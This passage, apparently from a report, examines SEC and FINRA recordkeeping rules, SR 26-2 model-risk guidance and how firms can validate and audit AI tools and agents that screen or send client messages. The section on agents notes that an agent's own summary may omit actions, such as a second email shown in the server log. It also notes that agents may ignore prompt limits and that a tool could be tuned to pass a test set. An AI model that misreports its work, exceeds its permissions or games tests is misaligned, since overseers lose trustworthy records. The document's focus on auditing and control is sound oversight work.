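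Cooley's argument is more convincing about what form a record can take than about which records an adviser must keep, which still depends on the rule's list. A summary that the adviser emails to a client after recommending a fund easily fits the list. An unsent transcript of the same meeting is a harder case, especially if it also includes an hour of unrelated conversation. The adviser could keep the transcript instead of deleting it, but that also has a drawback, because SEC staff may examine an adviser's records whether or not the rule required the adviser to make them.

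A transcript can also be wrong. If the client said "I'm not comfortable with that risk" and the notetaker dropped the "not", the firm's best evidence of the conversation shows the opposite of what the client said. An auditor who has only the transcript can't detect the error. An auditor could check it against the audio if the firm kept it, but many firms don't want to record every meeting.

### The push to keep less

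In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), the trade association SIFMA asked the SEC to declare that AI-generated meeting summaries, transcripts, and the inputs and outputs of any AI tool aren't communications. It also asked to exclude closed captions, text in shared documents and material in data rooms. Broker-dealers would have to keep only communications sent to customers or prospects about the firm's business. Firms with reasonable policies would get a safe harbor from liability when a message isn't captured, and advisers would have to keep records for three years instead of five.

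SIFMA mainly argues that the costs bring no benefit. It counts more than 90 SEC cases over off-channel communications, with penalties of over $2.2 billion, or roughly $24 million per case. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, complained that these actions revealed no violations beyond breaches of the record rules and other administrative lapses. That complaint has some force against the size of the penalties, but it is weaker as evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because an investigator would need those messages to find other violations.

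SIFMA's proposed exclusion for AI outputs has a gap for chatbots. SIFMA justifies the exclusion on the ground that inputs and outputs don't pass between natural persons and aren't sent to or received from customers. That reasoning fits an adviser's prompt, but a chatbot's reply is an AI output that a customer receives. SIFMA's list, if read literally, would exclude the reply even though the reasoning doesn't cover it. If the SEC based a rule on this proposal, it would need to specify whether the list or the reasoning governs. Otherwise, a firm could claim that it need not keep advice a customer acted on.

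SIFMA does not propose to change supervisory duties, so a firm would still have to review internal messages under FINRA's rules, but it could then delete them. An examiner would find a log entry showing that an analyst had reviewed a message and found nothing wrong, but could not check the entry against the message. Even the current three-year retention period can end before an examiner arrives, because FINRA now visits some lower-risk firms only every six years.

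The SEC has been moving in SIFMA's direction. Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, said in a speech carried by Mondo Visione that the advisers' rule reflects a "paper-based mindset", and that any changes his staff recommend should not depend on a particular technology. Advisers' and funds' trade groups also pressed for changes in a joint letter, *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements*, which the Investment Adviser Association announced in *SEC Should Adapt Recordkeeping Rules for 21st Century* (2026). They argue that the SEC needs good policy reasons for each record it requires, and that AI makes the problem worse by generating more data of more kinds.

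The SEC's 2026 rulemaking agenda includes amendments to Rule 204-2 and a clarification of "business as such" in Rule 17a-4. National Law Review's *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* expects the SEC to define which electronic communications advisers must keep, and hopes for some clarity about AI. On November 30, 2026, Corso (2026) reported that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose an update to lessen advisers' "compliance burdens". That step starts the process for advisers only and does not change what anyone must keep today. A firm that deletes its prompts now is relying on a rule the SEC hasn't yet proposed.

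A firm may have good reasons to keep prompts whatever the SEC decides. FINRA links prompt and output logs to accountability and troubleshooting, and a firm that relies on an AI tool for supervision will struggle to demonstrate either without those logs. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for every flag and every message that reaches a client, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Approving a tool in place of each message

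A firm that can't review all its messages can instead approve the tool that writes or screens them. It can already do this for much of its correspondence, and Notice 26-14 would extend the option to many retail communications. The sign-off then covers tool behavior that no one has seen yet.

Banks have the most experience with approving models. Their main guide since 2011 was the letter SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but regulators may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance doesn't bind broker-dealers, but they can use its tested vocabulary.

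SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A classifier that scores messages fits this definition, but a word list doesn't, because its fixed rules aren't based on such theory. A language model that reads a written policy and gives reasons is also outside the guidance, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose controls for them under their general risk management. Banks therefore have detailed advice about classifiers, whose behavior they can already measure fairly well, but much less about language models, which write persuasive explanations.

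The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said in April that the agencies planned to address this with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. A separate FDIC request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agentic AI but concerns technology examinations.

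The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap, although it creates no new requirements and banks needn't use it to assess themselves. It recommends starting with a testable purpose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system is allowed to do, which data it may use, and when it must stop for a person. A securities firm could write, "Drafts monthly summaries for funds on the approved list, takes figures only from current fact sheets, and makes no recommendation to a named client," whereas "Helps advisers communicate" would be too vague to test.

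The Harbor reply would break the last of those limits even if the fund suited the client. Under the OCC's framework, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This helps auditors, because it is much easier to check whether a draft names a client than whether the advice was good.

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts, and each becomes harder with message tools.

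Conceptual soundness is whether a model's design suits its purpose. The Federal Reserve accepts that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. The explanation tests described earlier can serve as interpretability measures for a surveillance classifier.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. A bank can check its loan default predictions this way because it eventually learns who defaulted, but a firm that searches for misconduct may never learn which unflagged messages broke a rule. It therefore has to build a test set of messages whose status it knows. The set should include real and planted violations, many harmless messages that resemble violations and, for a drafting tool, requests the tool ought to refuse. The firm needs to keep this set away from the vendor, because the tool's next version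 could otherwise score better on the test without performing better in use.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a tool's performance lasts. If reviewers normally correct 4 percent of its drafts, they will correct about 20 in a week with 500 drafts. Chance alone would push the count above 33 less than once in 300 weeks, so the firm could investigate whenever that happens. If a vendor update doubled the correction rate to 8 percent, the count would exceed 33 in most weeks. But this only works while reviewers stay alert. When they grow tired or come to trust the tool, they correct fewer drafts, and the tool appears to have improved.

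SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get something changed. A compliance officer who found the classifier's weakness but couldn't delay its launch would not meet that standard. The guidance places more weight on the rigor of the experts' work than on where they sit in the organization. This helps a small firm that can't afford a validation department, though the firm still has to find someone other than the person who chose the tool to challenge it.

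### When the tool changes

A firm approves a tool in a particular configuration. It should treat the model, the instructions, the documents the tool can retrieve, the flagging threshold and the tool's permissions as parts of that configuration, because changing any of them can change the tool's behavior. For example, a new fact-sheet database could introduce errors into every draft even if the model version stays the same.

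Vendors may make such changes without asking. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that they may alter the underlying model or add AI features while the contract stays the same, and suggests contract terms on material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. Notice is only useful if the firm has time to act on it, so the firm should ask for a period in which it can run the new version on its test set and stay on the old one if the results are bad. Small firms often lack the bargaining power to get this, but they can at least submit the same test messages every week and look for sudden changes in the results.

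Bank regulators are loosening their general guidance on vendors at the same time. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* says the regulators' draft would match oversight more closely to each vendor's risk and accept that some risk will remain. Comments closed on November 16, 2026. A surveillance vendor should rank as fairly high risk, because a fault in its product could leave millions of messages unexamined.

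Changes are harder to assess when a tool doesn't give the same answer every time. Auditors like to replay a decision by submitting the stored input again and comparing the result with the log. With a fixed set of rules, a different result means that somebody changed the input, the rules or the record. But suppose a language model flags a certain message on 70 percent of runs. Two runs agree with probability

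0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

so a replay will contradict an honest log 42 percent of the time. More runs don't entirely solve this. If the log says the model didn't flag a message and 20 replays all flag it, the chance of "no flag" on any one run could still be as high as 14 percent. The log may be false, or the firm may have been unlucky.

Some tools let the firm turn off random word choice, which makes an answer easier to reproduce, but small differences in how servers process requests can still change it. Model providers also retire old versions, often before a three-year record period ends. Once a version is retired, nobody can replay the decisions it made. An output stored in 2026 is therefore better evidence of what happened than anything an auditor can produce three years later.

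Back-testing, or running a model on past cases with known results, has a similar weakness. Suppose the current version catches 160 of 200 known violations and the vendor's new version catches 154. If 40 of the messages are borderline, with an even chance of a flag on each run, the count for either version will vary with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The difference between the two counts will have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a drop of six could easily be random variation.

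Running each version ten times and comparing the averages reduces the second figure to 1.4. A fall of six in the average would then be strong evidence that the new version is worse on this test set. This takes 4,000 runs instead of 400, which is inexpensive relative to surveillance budgets. The firm should avoid running the new version repeatedly until it gets 160 and filing only that result.

Under the OCC's framework, testing a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or the vendor changes it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). An approval certificate should have an expiry date, or at least lapse when any part of the configuration changes.

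### Agents that act before anyone signs

An AI agent can carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. It might read a client's email, look up the account, write an answer and send it. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert, describes several kinds of agent that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including conversational agents and agents that monitor surveillance alerts. The risks he lists include agents acting without human approval and exceeding their authority. He also warns that long chains of steps can make a result hard to trace.

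A record of an agent's work has to cover every step. The firm should take it from the systems the agent used, not only from the agent's own summary, which may be as incomplete as any other written explanation. If the agent reports that it answered a question about fees, but the mail server's log shows that it sent two emails, the firm should rely on the log.

Permissions are some of the strongest evidence available to firms. If an agent's account cannot send external email, an auditor can confirm from the settings that it sent none through that account. A prompt instruction not to send email is much weaker evidence, since the agent may not follow it. Steptoe notes that changing an agent's authority can raise its risk even if the model stays the same, so the firm needs to record permission changes as carefully as model changes.

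Suppose an AI agent sends 600 replies an hour while one employee watches. At two minutes each, she can read 30 of them, or 5 percent. If she finds a wrong fee and takes ten minutes to confirm it and stop the agent, another 100 replies will have gone out. She is accountable because her name is on the record, but she has little control over what the agent sends. According to Steptoe's summary of the OCC's point, a reviewer needs enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, and just naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight.

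The OCC's illustrative tiers place agent-initiated customer communications in the second-highest of four risk groups. FINRA's rules would not require prior approval for the same message if it went to only one retail investor. A firm in a banking group could therefore have the same chatbot examined under both approaches, one based on the harm a mistake could cause and the other on the number of recipients.

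US bank regulators want to know whether banks can track and audit AI agents' decisions, keep people involved in the important ones and shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A surveillance agent that closes alerts raises the same issues in a securities firm. If it closes 900 of 1,000 alerts and analysts handle the rest, the firm can't truthfully say that a person reviewed every alert, even if a supervisor signed the monthly report.

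### Wording a sign-off

The following table lists statements that a firm might ask an employee to sign. A statement is verifiable if an auditor who wasn't present could confirm it from records or by repeating a check. It is partly verifiable if evidence could disprove it, or could support it without proving it.

| Sign-off statement | Status | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The client received exactly the text that I approved." | Verifiable | Approved and sent versions, stored with a trail of any changes |
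| "My account approved this text before first use." | Verifiable | Time-stamped approval tied to that version, and the time of sending |
| "The return figure matches the fact sheet." | Verifiable | A stored copy of the fact sheet used at the time |
| "I read the whole message." | Partly verifiable | Time spent and pages opened, which can disprove it, and the reviewer's record on planted errors |
| "The message is fair and balanced." | Partly verifiable | The message, product terms and client file, reread by a qualified person who hasn't seen the first decision |
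| "The message omits nothing material." | Partly verifiable | A checklist for required disclosures, and an independent reading of the source documents for everything else |
| "The tool flagged this message for the reason shown." | Partly verifiable | Repeated tests with edited copies on the same model version |
| "The tool's reason did not influence my decision." | Not verifiable | None if the reviewer saw the reason first; a decision recorded beforehand would support a narrower statement |
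| "This version passed the firm's tests on June 1." | Verifiable | The test set, pass marks, configuration and results of every run |
| "The tool still works as it did when we approved it." | Partly verifiable | Change logs, vendor notices and regular repeat tests |
| "The agent did only what we authorized." | Partly verifiable | Permission settings and complete logs from every system it could reach |
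| "The unflagged messages contain no violations." | Not verifiable | A random sample can only put an upper limit on the rate |
| "We captured every business message our staff sent." | Not verifiable | Account lists and daily counts can reveal gaps in approved channels, but not messages on personal phones |
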